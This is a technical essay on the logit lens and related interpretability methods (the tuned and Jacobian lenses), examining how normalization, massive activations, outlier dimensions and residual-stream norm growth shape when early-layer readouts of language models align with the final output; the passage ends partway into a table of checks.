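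In GPT-2, a uniform readout has a divergence of at most ln V, or 10.8 nats. If an early readout is confidently wrong and starts at 30 nats, an infinite temperature makes it uniform, which removes at least 64% of the divergence but also erases all the information in the readout. The share removed is therefore meaningful only when compared with the divergence of a uniform distribution.

Fitting one temperature per layer may also understate the role of scale, because entropy neurons act more strongly on some inputs than on others. Fitting a separate temperature for every input would allow for this, but it would add far more free parameters to the test. In LayerNorm models, researchers would have to decide whether to rescale the bias term.

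The tuned lens applies its learned map before the final normalization, so multiplying the state by a constant has no effect. The map can change the readout's sharpness only by changing the state's direction, for example by shrinking components that W_U maps to zero. The tuned lens's improvement over the logit lens therefore mixes corrections of temperature with corrections of content, so it does not resolve how to interpret an early readout's confidence.

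No published study appears to have run the one-number test on the logit lens. The nearest relative is a method for generating text faster, which Wen and Feng (2026), in *SpecBound*, built around drafting easy tokens from early layers. They saw shallow layers give high probability to wrong tokens, and they divide the logits at layer ℓ by

T_ℓ = 1 + α(1 − ℓ/L)

With α = 0.2, the temperature falls from about 1.2 in the first layer to 1 in the last. This schedule was chosen by hand and applies to output matrices trained separately for each layer. It shows that early predictions can be too sharp as well as too flat, but it gives no estimate of the temperature of a logit-lens readout.

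## Constant offsets and outlier dimensions

The final normalization removes a state's overall scale but keeps the relative sizes of its components. If one coordinate accounts for most of a state's norm, the rest of the state is smaller when it reaches the unembedding than it would be otherwise.

### One very large coordinate

Suppose one coordinate of a state is 3 and all the others together have norm 1. The large coordinate then accounts for 90% of the squared norm. Even if W_U gives it zero weight, it makes the normalization divisor √(1² + 3²) ≈ 3.2 times larger, so every logit is about 3.2 times smaller.

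If the ignored coordinate holds a share s of the squared norm, it multiplies the logits by √(1 − s). The table applies this to a state whose logits for three tokens would otherwise be 6, 3 and 0.

| Share of squared norm in the ignored coordinate | Logits shrink by a factor of | Logits | Probability of the top token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1 | (6, 3, 0) | 0.95 |
| 50% | 1.4 | (4.2, 2.1, 0) | 0.88 |
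| 90% | 3.2 | (1.9, 0.9, 0) | 0.65 |
| 99% | 10 | (0.6, 0.3, 0) | 0.44 |
| 99.9% | 32 | (0.2, 0.1, 0) | 0.37 |

If a late layer then erases the large coordinate by adding −3 to it, the top token's probability in the 90% case jumps from 0.65 to 0.95, and the entropy falls from 0.85 to 0.21 nats. The layer has added no information about the next word, and every other coordinate is unchanged. A frozen-scale readout would not change, because it uses the same divisor before and after. Comparing it with the renormalized readout would therefore expose this kind of sharpening.

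A large coordinate that W_U does read has a second effect. Let D_rest be the logit difference between two tokens that the rest of the state would give on its own after normalization, and let D_large be the difference that the large coordinate would give on its own. For RMSNorm, the combined state gives

D = √(1 − s) · D_rest + √s · D_large

If the rest favours A by 4 and the large coordinate favours B by 2, then at s = 0.9 A's lead over B is 1.26 − 1.90 = −0.63, so B ranks first. Erasing the coordinate puts A ahead by 4. If the coordinate is nearly the same on every input, it acts as a constant offset that pushes every readout toward the same tokens. The same formula applies when an offset lies along a direction that mixes many coordinates.

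*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) argues that a coordinate can grow very large "without much altering what the next block computes", since each block normalizes its input. This is true when the whole state grows by the same factor. When one coordinate grows alone, from 90% to 99% of the squared norm, the state turns by only 13 degrees, but normalization shrinks the other coordinates by a further factor of 3.2. Later layers can learn weights that compensate for this at their own depth, but the logit lens applies an unembedding that was trained only on final states.

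### Rogue dimensions in GPT-2

In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) measured how much each of the 768 coordinates contributed to the average cosine between the states of two random tokens. They used 500,000 token pairs from Wikipedia text and tested GPT-2 small, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, all with 12 layers. One to five coordinates, which they call rogue dimensions, often dominated the average cosine. In XLNet's eleventh layer, one coordinate contributed more than 99% of it.

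These figures also give a lower bound on each coordinate's average share of the squared norm. A coordinate's average contribution across random pairs is the square of its average value after each state is divided by its norm, and this can't exceed that share. The table gives the bound for the three largest contributors at several depths of GPT-2 small.

| State after layer | Average cosine | Part of it from three coordinates | Minimum share of squared norm |
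| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.48 | 16% | 8% |
| 1 | 0.63 | 64% | 40% |
| 5 | 0.52 | 73% | 38% |
| 8 | 0.46 | 67% | 31% |
| 11 | 0.64 | 81% | 52% |
| 12 | 0.89 | 97% | 86% |

If W_U ignored these coordinates, a share of 31% would shrink the logits by a factor of 1.2, and a share of 52% by a factor of 1.4. The minimum shares rise toward the end of the network, which would flatten late readouts instead of sharpening them. But the true shares in the middle layers could be higher, so the direction of the trend is uncertain. The last row is also hard to compare with the others because the models came from Hugging Face, whose GPT-2 code normally applies the final normalization before returning the last state. The normalization's gain and bias therefore probably contribute to the jump.

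Timkey and van Schijndel also set single coordinates to zero in the last four layers and measured how much the model's output changed. In GPT-2 and XLNet, removing a dominant coordinate had almost no effect. However, they zeroed the coordinate's gain and bias, which are applied after the division, so the coordinate still contributed to the divisor. The experiment therefore suggests that W_U nearly ignores GPT-2's largest coordinates, as in the worked example, but it does not test how much they shrink the other coordinates.

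The other coordinates still carry usable information in late layers. When Timkey and van Schijndel subtracted each coordinate's average and divided by its standard deviation, similarities between late states matched human judgments of word similarity about as well as similarities between middle states did. Belrose and colleagues point out that rogue dimensions tend to be spread unevenly across layers. A logit lens that depends on their presence or absence could therefore make early predictions look worse than they are.

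### Massive activations

Some values are far more extreme but occur at only a few token positions. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls a value a massive activation if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in its hidden state. In Llama-2-7B, such values occur in two fixed coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The two largest have magnitudes of about 2,600 and 1,500, while the median is 0.2.

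Together those two values have a norm of about 3,000. Even if the remaining 4,094 coordinates had a root mean square of 1, five times the median, their norm would be 64. The two massive activations would then make the other coordinates about 48 times smaller after normalization than they would be without them.

The values hardly depend on the text, but the model needs them. Replacing them with their averages left Llama-2-7B's perplexity on WikiText at 5.47, while setting them to zero made it infinite. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that later tokens attend mostly to these positions, which adds a nearly fixed vector to the output of the attention sublayers.

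*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces which sublayers write the massive activations and which cancel them by writing values of the opposite sign. The table converts the paper's sublayer numbers into layers.

| Model | Number of layers | Massive activations appear in layer | Cancelled in layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 2 | 31 |
| Llama-2-13B | 40 | 4 | 39 and 40 |
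| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 4 and 5 | 27 and 28 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 5 | 45 to 48 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 7 | 35 and 36 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 7 | 40 |

The late cancellation matches the worked example. In the layers between, normalization makes the affected states almost identical even for different tokens, with cosines close to 1. A logit lens at these positions should therefore list nearly the same words for any token until the last few layers. The readout then changes abruptly, even if those layers compute nothing new about the next word.

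The first token reliably produces massive activations because it can attend only to itself. At that position, each attention sublayer applies the same linear map in every prompt, which turns the state toward a particular trigger direction. An early feed-forward sublayer then produces an output that grows with the square of the state's component along that direction. In all seven models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first.

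The late cancellation does not occur in every model. In the ordinary pre-norm baseline in *Multi-Gate Residuals*, the largest values kept rising before the output layer. Researchers also disagree about whether models need massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models and found that normalizing each sublayer's output as well as its input reduced the largest value from 3,818 to 520 and slightly improved perplexity, from 10.1 to 9.8.

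In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, Vemula (2026) tested whether massive activations arise because one residual stream has to serve as both working memory and output. He gave models of 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected output channel, and the massive activations reappeared there. Vemula takes this as a sign that they serve a function. The result rules out the shared-stream explanation, but the normalization experiment is better evidence on whether models need such large values, because it nearly removed them without increasing perplexity. Vemula's finding suggests that a dedicated output channel would not by itself give clean early readouts.

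### First-token and padding positions

In GPT-2, massive activations occur only at the first position. Baroni and colleagues saw the norm at that position rise sharply in layer 2 of GPT-2 small, in layer 3 of GPT-2 medium, and between layers 7 and 13 of GPT-2 XL. It then falls rapidly toward its earlier level in the final layers. In GPT-2 XL, the norm at padding tokens rises and falls in the same way.

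The state at the first position also points in an almost constant direction. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 small, Timkey and van Schijndel found an average cosine above 0.99 between states at the first position, compared with 0.62 at other positions.

Averages over positions should leave these states out. Suppose a prompt has ten tokens, and the first state has norm 3,600 while the other nine have norm 300. The average is 630, more than twice the typical norm. If the first state's norm then falls to 300, the average drops by about half, although the other nine norms have not changed.

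The same problem affects readouts. If the KL divergence at the first position stays at 10 nats until the last layers and then drops to zero, the average over ten tokens falls by 1 nat, which would look like late alignment across the whole prompt. Over 1,000 tokens, the average would fall by only 0.01 nats, so the distortion matters mainly for short prompts.

Work on removing LayerNorm already treats these positions separately. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024) notes that the scale of the residual stream varies little between inputs, except at the first position and at end-of-text tokens. It therefore used a separate average scale for the first position. When Baroni and colleagues penalized differences in scale, they excluded both kinds of position from the target average.

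Dropping the first position is enough to exclude massive activations in GPT-2 and Llama-2-13B. Llama-2-7B also has them at the first full stop or line break, and Mistral-7B and Phi-2 have them at punctuation and at words such as "and" and "of". For these three models, it would be safer to exclude any position with a value above Sun, Chen and colleagues' threshold. There is no reason to include padding positions in a study of next-word predictions, since they contain no text.

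### Outlier dimensions that favour common words

An outlier dimension is large on most inputs, unlike massive activations, which affect a few positions. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) looked for outlier dimensions in the last layer of eight models. They gave each model 50,000 100-word Wikipedia passages and counted a dimension as an outlier if its median size was among the largest 1% of all values in the layer. They then set all the outlier dimensions to zero.

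| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy | Accuracy without them | Distinct tokens predicted | Distinct tokens without them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 7,504 | 11,116 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 6,334 | 7,098 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 8,034 | 12,030 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 8,317 | 13,320 |
| Qwen-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 8,171 | 11,233 |
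| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 7,911 | 9,026 |
| Gemma-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 8,229 | 8,539 |
| Stable-12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 8,029 | 1,821 |

Removing the same number of random coordinates changed accuracy by no more than 0.1%. In the first five models, removing the outlier dimensions lowered accuracy and made the predictions more varied, because the models chose common words less often. Keeping only the outlier dimensions had the opposite effect. Pythia-12B then predicted just 195 different tokens, and it chose " the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages. The last three models did not follow this pattern, so the pattern is common in language models but not necessary.

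The outlier dimensions favor much the same tokens whatever the context. In Pythia-12B, they add about 5 to the logit of " the" even when the model correctly predicts " States" instead, so the other 5,084 coordinates have to outweigh that contribution. Macocco and colleagues compare the outlier dimensions to a constant term. The dimensions therefore act much like the final bias β, even in the four of these models that have no such bias.

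Most of these coordinates are not outliers in earlier layers. An early readout may therefore lack the final output's preference for common words. At the scale of Pythia's final logits, adding 5 to the logit of " the" multiplies its odds by 148 relative to a token that gets no such addition. When late layers add such a preference, readouts move closer to the final output without any new information about the specific text.

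How much of the preference is missing from early readouts depends on which component creates it. Macocco and colleagues multiply the last-layer values directly by the unembedding to get logits, so those values have apparently already passed through the final normalization. If the normalization's gain or bias makes a coordinate large, the logit lens applies the same gain or bias to early states, so their readouts would show part of the preference. If the last feed-forward sublayer makes the coordinate large, early readouts lack the preference. In Pythia-12B, both components have unusually large weights for many of the outlier dimensions. In Llama-3-8B, only the feed-forward sublayer seems to, so that model's early readouts should lack most of the preference.

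### Why the lens fails on GPT-Neo

GPT-Neo is EleutherAI's family of open models in the style of GPT-3. Logit-lens readouts of GPT-Neo-2.7B make little sense before layer 21, even with the last layer kept, but the tuned lens decodes sensible predictions from the same states.

Belrose and colleagues measured the bias of 4 to 5 bits in this model's average readouts using the version that keeps the last layer. With a bias of this size, words the model favours get 16 to 32 times less probability in the average readout than in the average output, on a geometric average weighted by how often the model predicts each word. The bias disappears only at the very end of the network.

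A shared offset could cause this kind of bias, and the embeddings of GPT-Neo-125M, the smallest GPT-Neo model, have a large one. In comments on an online forum, one user reported that these embeddings have an average norm of 11.4 and that their mean has a norm of 11. The average cosine similarity between two embeddings was 0.93, and subtracting the mean reduced it to 0.0024.

The mean embedding accounts for about 11²/11.4², or 93%, of the squared norm, which matches the average cosine. The token-specific part has a norm of only about 3. If a readout normalized these embeddings directly, the offset would make the token-specific part about 3.8 times smaller, a slightly larger reduction than in the 90% example.

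GPT-Neo uses the same matrix for its embeddings and its unembedding, so the effect on a raw readout is easy to work out. Write each embedding as m + e_v, where m is the shared mean and e_v is the part specific to token v. If the input token is i, the raw logit of token v is

(m + e_i) · (m + e_v) = m·m + m·e_i + m·e_v + e_i·e_v

The first two terms are the same for every v, so the softmax cancels them. The last term raises the input token's logit by about 3² = 9. But m·e_v raises the logits of the same tokens for every input, and because m is long, a difference of 0.8 in the component of e_v along m also changes the logit by 9. According to the forum comments, this product ranks the token with the longest embedding first for every input, whereas in GPT-2 it ranks the input token first.

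The offset therefore explains why the 125M model's first readouts can be almost independent of the input. It would also bias the average readout for as long as it stayed in the residual stream. If late layers cancelled it, the readouts could suddenly become intelligible.

Even if the last layer cancels the offset, keeping that layer might help only partly. The layer normalizes its input, so its output is the right size to cancel the offset in a normal final state. If the offset in an early state has a different size, the layer would remove too much or too little of it.

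Nobody has shown that the embedding offset persists into the late layers of GPT-Neo, or which layer removes it. The bias measurement comes from the 2.7B model and the embedding figures from the 125M model, so the two may have different causes. A fixed offset also can't explain information that early states store along different directions from the final state. One commenter suspected that GPT-Neo is unusual because EleutherAI trained it without dropout, which randomly sets values to zero during training, but nobody in the comments tested this.

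The logit lens fails differently on BLOOM and OPT-125M, where Belrose and colleagues found that the top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. A dominant constant offset would produce the same top tokens for every input, so these readouts must still contain a strong token-specific part.

A direct test would be to subtract the average state at each layer of GPT-Neo, add the average final state, and apply the lens again. The added average would have to be scaled to match the early state, because at full size it could dominate an early state with a small norm. If the readouts became sensible, the offset would be the main problem. If only their average word distribution improved, the early states would also have to differ from the final state in direction.

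## Does the direction turn late?

A short argument seems to rule out norm growth as the cause of late alignment:

1. The standard logit lens ignores the overall norm of a state.
2. Its readouts still come to resemble the model's output only in the last part of many networks.
3. Therefore, overall norm does not cause the late alignment of these readouts.

The argument is sound, apart from the negligible constant in the divisor, but it covers only the overall norm of a state. Growth can also affect the state's direction, because a state is the sum of everything that earlier layers wrote, and longer vectors have more influence on the sum's direction.

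### How growth bends the direction

Write R for the sum of all updates after layer ℓ, so that h_L = h_ℓ + R. Dividing both sides by the final norm gives

h_L/‖h_L‖ = (‖h_ℓ‖/‖h_L‖) · (h_ℓ/‖h_ℓ‖) + (‖R‖/‖h_L‖) · (R/‖R‖)

The final direction is a sum of the early direction and the direction of the later updates, weighted by their relative sizes. If the later layers write long vectors, the final state points mostly in the direction of those vectors. The early state then looks poorly aligned with the final state, even if no layer erased anything.

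Suppose R is orthogonal to h_ℓ. The dot product of h_ℓ with h_L is then just ‖h_ℓ‖², so

cos(h_ℓ, h_L) = ‖h_ℓ‖² / (‖h_ℓ‖ · ‖h_L‖) = ‖h_ℓ‖/‖h_L‖

The table gives a calculated baseline, not a measurement, for a 48-layer model. One version continues GPT-2 XL's norm growth of 4.5% per layer to the last layer, and the other uses the √ℓ growth that equal-sized, unrelated updates would give.

| Layers before the end | Cosine with the final state, 4.5% growth | Cosine with the final state, √ℓ growth |
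| --- | --- | --- |
| 24 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| 12 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

Steady exponential growth is enough to make alignment with the final state look late, even when every layer in the calculation does the same thing. With 4.5% growth, the cosine rises by 0.09 over the five layers after the halfway point and by 0.20 over the last five. With √ℓ growth, the corresponding gains are 0.07 and 0.05, so the curve flattens toward the end.

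Real updates are not exactly orthogonal to earlier states. If R contains a · h_ℓ plus an orthogonal remainder, the cosine becomes

cos(h_ℓ, h_L) = (1 + a) · ‖h_ℓ‖/‖h_L‖

If a is positive, later layers reinforce the early state. If a is between −1 and 0, they partly erase it, and at a = −1 they remove it. GPT-2 XL's updates are partly aligned with the residual stream, so its cosines are probably above the baseline. Researchers can compute a directly, because 1 + a = h_ℓ · h_L/‖h_ℓ‖². Orthogonal additions don't affect this quantity, so it distinguishes content that later layers erased from content that they only outweighed.

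Comparing only neighbouring layers can hide a large cumulative turn. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) reports cosines above 0.95 between successive states in layers such as 23 to 28 and classifies those layers as idle. But at 4.5% growth, the orthogonal baseline for neighbouring layers is 1/1.045, or 0.957. If six layers each produce a cosine of 0.95 and turn the state in a new perpendicular direction, the total cosine is 0.95⁶ = 0.74, a turn of about 43 degrees.

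### Aligned with the final state or with the answer

A readout does not compare an early state with the final state. It compares it with the rows of the unembedding. In an RMSNorm model, the logit of token v is

z_v = √d · ‖u_v‖ · cos(u_v, h_ℓ)

where u_v is the token's row of W_U multiplied by the gain. A state can be close to the final state but far from the answer's row, or the reverse. Suppose the unembedding ignores the first of three coordinates and reads the logits of A and B from the other two.

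| Early state | Final state | Cosine between them | Top token early | Top token at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (10, 0, 1) | (10, 3, 1) | 0.96 | B | A |
| (0, 2, 1) | (10, 4, 2) | 0.41 | A | A |

Growth affects these two kinds of alignment differently. Adding a long vector that W_U maps to zero moves the final state away from the early one but doesn't change the order of the tokens. Ignoring the bias, the order of A and B changes only if later layers add a preference for one token that is larger than the early preference for the other. So a late change in ranking is a real change of direction, and norm growth can't produce that change in ranking unless the updates favour different tokens.

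Norm growth does make a late change in direction easier. GPT-2 XL's feed-forward outputs grow at about the same rate as its residual stream, so an output at layer 41 is roughly five times as long as one at layer 5. If both are at the same angle to the answer's row of the unembedding matrix, the later output adds about five times as much to the answer's score before the final layer normalization.

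Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, measured alignment with tokens directly by computing the cosine between each state and the embeddings of the current input token and the next token in the text. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, the states switched from aligning with the input token to aligning with the next token at around layer 17. Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B showed a similar switch at other depths.

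In a grid of words decoded from Gemma on a passage about the Fourier transform, layers 0 to 6 mostly gave back the input token, and layers 21 to 26 gave plausible continuations. Many readouts in between were fragments of code or words unrelated to the text.

Overall norm can't cause the switch because cosine similarity ignores it, but the relative size of old and new content can. The state starts as the input token's embedding, which stays in the sum until later layers outweigh or erase it. Lys and colleagues also used the actual next word as the target instead of the model's own prediction, so the output curve reflects the model's mistakes as well as the state of its computation.

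They then tried weakening the old content in 12-layer models with 150 million parameters:

h_{ℓ+1} = α · h_ℓ + F_ℓ(Norm(h_ℓ))

Setting α below 1 gives a new update more weight without making it longer. When the model learned where to apply this during training, it did so at the last layer, and accuracy rose by 0.3 to 0.8 points on four text collections. This fits the idea that turning away from the input near the end helps a model. It is weak evidence, though, because weakening the first layer alone worked best in a separate test of fixed positions.

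In other models, the answer appears well before the last layer. *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) applied the logit lens to GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama models with up to 14 billion parameters, using short stories that chain together two to ten family relations and end with a line such as "Therefore, Juan is Kenneth's". In every model, from about two-thirds of the way through the layers, the readouts gave very high total probability to the 14 possible family words.

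In almost all of the models, that probability dipped again in the final layers and the entropy rose. Temperature could explain both changes, but not a loss of accuracy. Phi-4-Reasoning reached up to 50% accuracy on ten-step stories at intermediate layers and fell to 10% at the output, where the top token was often a blank to be filled in. Its final layers turned the state away from the right answer. Curth and colleagues suspect that this happened partly because they did not use the chat format the model was trained to expect.

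In Phi-4-Reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B and two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, accuracy on stories with short chains began to rise several layers before accuracy on stories with long ones. The final normalization, the unembedding and the average norm at a given layer are nearly the same for both kinds of story, so they can't easily explain the gap. A weak early preference might take longer to overcome the same constant offset, but the states would still have to differ between short and long chains.

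### Gradual drift in Pythia

When Belrose and colleagues compared the covariance matrices of different layers, they measured the similarity of two matrices A and B by a cosine taken over all matrix entries:

⟨A, B⟩ / (‖A‖ · ‖B‖)

Multiplying every state in a layer by 3 multiplies the layer's covariance matrix by 9, but this measure cancels that factor. In Pythia-12B, two outlier dimensions appear at layer 4 and dominate the comparison. Belrose and colleagues found a smooth drift with depth after removing those two dimensions.

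The drift affects decoding. Belrose and colleagues applied each layer's tuned-lens map, called a translator, to the states of every other layer and measured how much the prediction loss rose. The loss rose more when the two layers' covariance matrices were less similar (the rank correlation between similarity and loss increase was −0.78). Translators also transferred worse from layers with the outlier dimensions to layers without them than in the opposite direction.

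Dividing out the overall norm doesn't remove every effect of growth from this result. If later updates vary independently of the early state, their covariance matrix adds to the early one. If they also vary along different directions, the similarity equals the norm of the early matrix divided by the norm of the final one, which is another form of the orthogonal baseline. Steady accumulation would therefore produce smooth drift, but it doesn't predict the sharp change that often occurs at the last layer.

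Another of their measurements suggests that the move toward better predictions is also spread across layers. In Pythia-6.9B, each layer's update pointed slightly toward lower loss at least 95% of the time. The cosine between the update and the loss-lowering direction never exceeded 0.05 in size, but unrelated vectors with that many dimensions would almost always give values many times smaller. Removing any single layer except the first barely raised the loss, so no single late layer is responsible for turning the state toward the output.

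### A change halfway through Llama 3.1 70B

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured how strongly each layer changes the state. Their main results come from Llama 3.1 70B on ten grade-school maths problems. For each layer, they divided the norm of the update by the norm of the state and computed the cosine between the update and the state. These are the r and c that determine the growth rate.

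| Part of the network | Relative size of updates | Cosine with the state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First layer | Similar to the rest of the first half | Near zero |
| Next few layers | Fairly steady | Mostly positive |
| Rest of the first half | Fairly steady | Mostly negative |
| Second half | Much smaller | Positive |
| Last few layers | Rising again | Positive |

Csordás and colleagues interpret a negative cosine as a sign that the update erases existing content, a positive one as a sign that it strengthens that content, and a cosine of zero as a sign that it writes something new. They point out that an update can do several of these at once, in which case the new content doesn't show up in the cosine. A model may also store many features along overlapping directions, which would make the interpretation less reliable.

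The logit-lens readouts began to converge on the final output near the middle of the network. Their KL divergence from the output started to fall, and their top five tokens started to overlap more with the output's. This happened at about the depth where updates became small and began to point along the state, which is where each layer turns the state least.

This is evidence against growth as the main cause of late alignment in this model. If the readouts improved mainly because later updates outweighed earlier content, they should improve most where updates are large relative to the state. Instead, relatively small updates moved the readouts toward the output, which suggests that the content of those updates matters more than their size. Updates are larger again in the last few layers, so growth could contribute more there.

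A layer-skipping experiment supports this account. When Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer in the second half of the network for every token up to a chosen position, later positions hardly changed. But when they skipped layers at all positions, the late layers affected the model's predictions about as much as earlier ones did. The second half therefore seems to work mostly on the current prediction, so a readout taken before it misses changes that the model makes later.

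### What the tuned lens can and cannot correct

The tuned lens learns a matrix A_ℓ and an offset b_ℓ for each layer:

tuned(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · Norm_final(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ) )

Belrose and colleagues started each A_ℓ at the identity and trained the translators for 250 steps to match the model's final output. On every model family they tested, the resulting predictions were better than the logit lens's.

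This improvement must come from the offset, from rotating the state, or from weighting some of its coordinates or directions more than others. Any of these can also change the effective temperature. A single multiplier that corrects the norm of early states can't contribute, because the final normalization would cancel it.

The offset b_ℓ makes the tuned lens sensitive to the norm of h_ℓ in a way that the logit lens is not. Doubling h_ℓ has the same effect as halving b_ℓ. Two states with the same direction but different norms can therefore give different readouts, and the offset has little effect at positions where the state's norm is exceptionally large.

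The learned offset's share of the tuned lens's improvement over the logit lens varies with depth. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues compared the lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). In the first third of the network, the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity, and removing the offset made the tuned lens's readouts almost the same as the logit lens's. Nearly all of the early improvement therefore came from the offset, which is the same for every input and so carries no information about a particular prompt.

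Further on, the tuned lens can predict the output too well to show what the model has computed so far. One of their prompts requires the model to identify a planet and then its colour. The tuned lens gave the final answer, "red", from 38% of the way through the network onward, while the intermediate step, "Mars", appeared only at lower ranks. Training rewards a translator for using any feature that helps predict the output, including early hints about what kind of word will come next. A good prediction from an early state therefore shows that the output was predictable, but not necessarily that the model had already computed it.

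Belrose and colleagues tested whether the tuned lens depends on features that the model uses. At layer 18 of 24 in Pythia-410M, they erased directions from the state one at a time. The directions that mattered most to the tuned lens also tended to matter most to the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89. The lens therefore probably doesn't rely on irrelevant patterns at that depth, but layer 18 is fairly late.

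### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026 to find out what a state tends to make the model say, now or later in the text. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Here it describes how a small change to the state at one position would change the last state at the same position or a later one. They averaged it over positions and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each:

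J_ℓ = average of ∂h_L(t′)/∂h_ℓ(t), for t′ ≥ t

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · Norm_final(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

If J_ℓ is the identity, this is the logit lens. The running sum shows what the Jacobian adds. At a single position,

∂h_L/∂h_ℓ = I + Σ ∂F_m(h_m)/∂h_ℓ

where I is the identity and the sum runs over the remaining layers. The identity part carries the state forward unchanged, and the rest is what later layers write in response to it. (Effects on later positions have no identity part, because the residual stream does not add one position's state to another's.)

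Gurnee and colleagues say that their lens corrects for changes in representation between layers, whereas the logit lens assumes the same coordinates throughout. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains that the representation can change because each layer can store a concept along whatever direction suits the next computation, and only the last layers have to match W_U. This is compatible with the running sum, in which an early vector never rotates, because a later layer can read a concept along one direction and write it again along another without changing the original vector.

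On the planet prompt, the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens gave "Mars" and "red" at similar depths in the upper layers, but produced word fragments before 58% of the depth. On all six sets of prompts with a known intermediate concept, the Jacobian lens recovered the concept more reliably than either alternative, though its lead over the logit lens was small on two sets. On the multi-step prompts, erasing the Jacobian lens's direction for the concept changed the model's output about twice as much as erasing the logit lens's direction.

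Other researchers have found similar results in open models. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B and finds the comparison of lenses persuasive. *J-Space* (2026) gives one example from the 34-layer Gemma-3-4B, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The Jacobian lens listed "spiders" from layer 21, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26.

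The Jacobian lens also gives noisy readouts in roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, though it should make most early readouts readable if a change of coordinates were the only problem. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether the model or the lens is responsible. The early layers may not yet hold content of this kind, or an averaged linear map may be too crude to cross so many layers.

In one experiment that didn't use the lens, they replaced a country's name with a mixture of two country embeddings and followed the state at that position through the network. As they changed the proportions, the state in early layers moved smoothly from one country to the other. From about 38% of the depth onward, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other. So something in the model does change near the depth where the lens's output becomes readable, but earlier states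 may still contain information that a better lens could read.

The Jacobian lens also shows late alignment. Its top tokens rarely match the model's next word in the early layers, do so slightly more often in the middle layers, and do so much more often in the last few. Before those last few layers, the top tokens tend to name concepts the model is working with. Part of the late turn in these models therefore seems to be a change of content, from intermediate concepts to the next word.

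### A test on GPT-2

A small independent test on GPT-2 gave the opposite ranking of the two lenses. It used 60 prompts and measured the rank each lens gave to the model's own top token. The Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers of GPT-2 small. In GPT-2 medium it did better at one layer of 23, with a median rank of 221 against 220. The code passed two checks, one of which was that it reproduced the logit lens's output exactly when J_ℓ was the identity.

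The result contradicts less of Gurnee and colleagues' case than it may appear to, because they also found that the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, and worse than the logit lens through most of the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, likewise distinguishes the logit and tuned lenses, which estimate the next token, from the Jacobian lens, which measures a state's influence on outputs. A fair test of the claim about coordinates would look for intermediate concepts, which the GPT-2 test did not do.

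Another reason to expect poor next-word predictions from the Jacobian lens is that it keeps only the matrix from a linear approximation of the later layers and drops the constant term. Like the logit lens, it therefore leaves out the average update those layers make, which the tuned lens can add through its offset.

The Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting each of the next five tokens from layer 9 of GPT-2 small, by 8 to 9 nats. This result is harder to dismiss, because the lens averages over effects on future positions and one might expect it to predict later tokens better. However, a concept that influences later text need not appear as one of the next five tokens.

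The results also depended heavily on constants and on the start of the text. The final bias accounts for much of the logit lens's good rank at layer 0. Subtracting it also moved the Jacobian lens's median rank there from 2,759 to 40,992, while a random ordering of GPT-2's vocabulary would give a median of about 25,000. Without the bias, the Jacobian lens therefore systematically ranked the model's answer near the bottom. A constant part of J_ℓ h_ℓ that lowers the scores of common words could cause this, and subtracting the average readout at each layer would test that explanation.

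Leaving the first 32 positions out of the Jacobian average improved the lens's typical early rank from 8,320 to 408, still far behind the logit lens. GPT-2's first position has massive activations, so the derivatives there may distort the average. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, excluding the first several positions made no meaningful difference.

In the test, fitting the Jacobian on 150 sequences instead of 30 barely changed the result. Gurnee and colleagues found that ten were enough for their lens to beat the others, so too little data is an unlikely explanation. Model size is a more plausible one. The two GPT-2 models have 124 and 355 million parameters, and Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether small models have the kind of representations their lens detects. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, which leaves less room for another lens to improve on it.

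### Checks for a study of late alignment

A few comparisons can separate scale, offsets and direction, which no single lens can do. Most need only the saved states and the model's own output matrix.

| Check | How to interpret the result |
| --- | --- |
| Compare the last readout with the model's own logits | A mismatch points to a missing or repeated final normalization |
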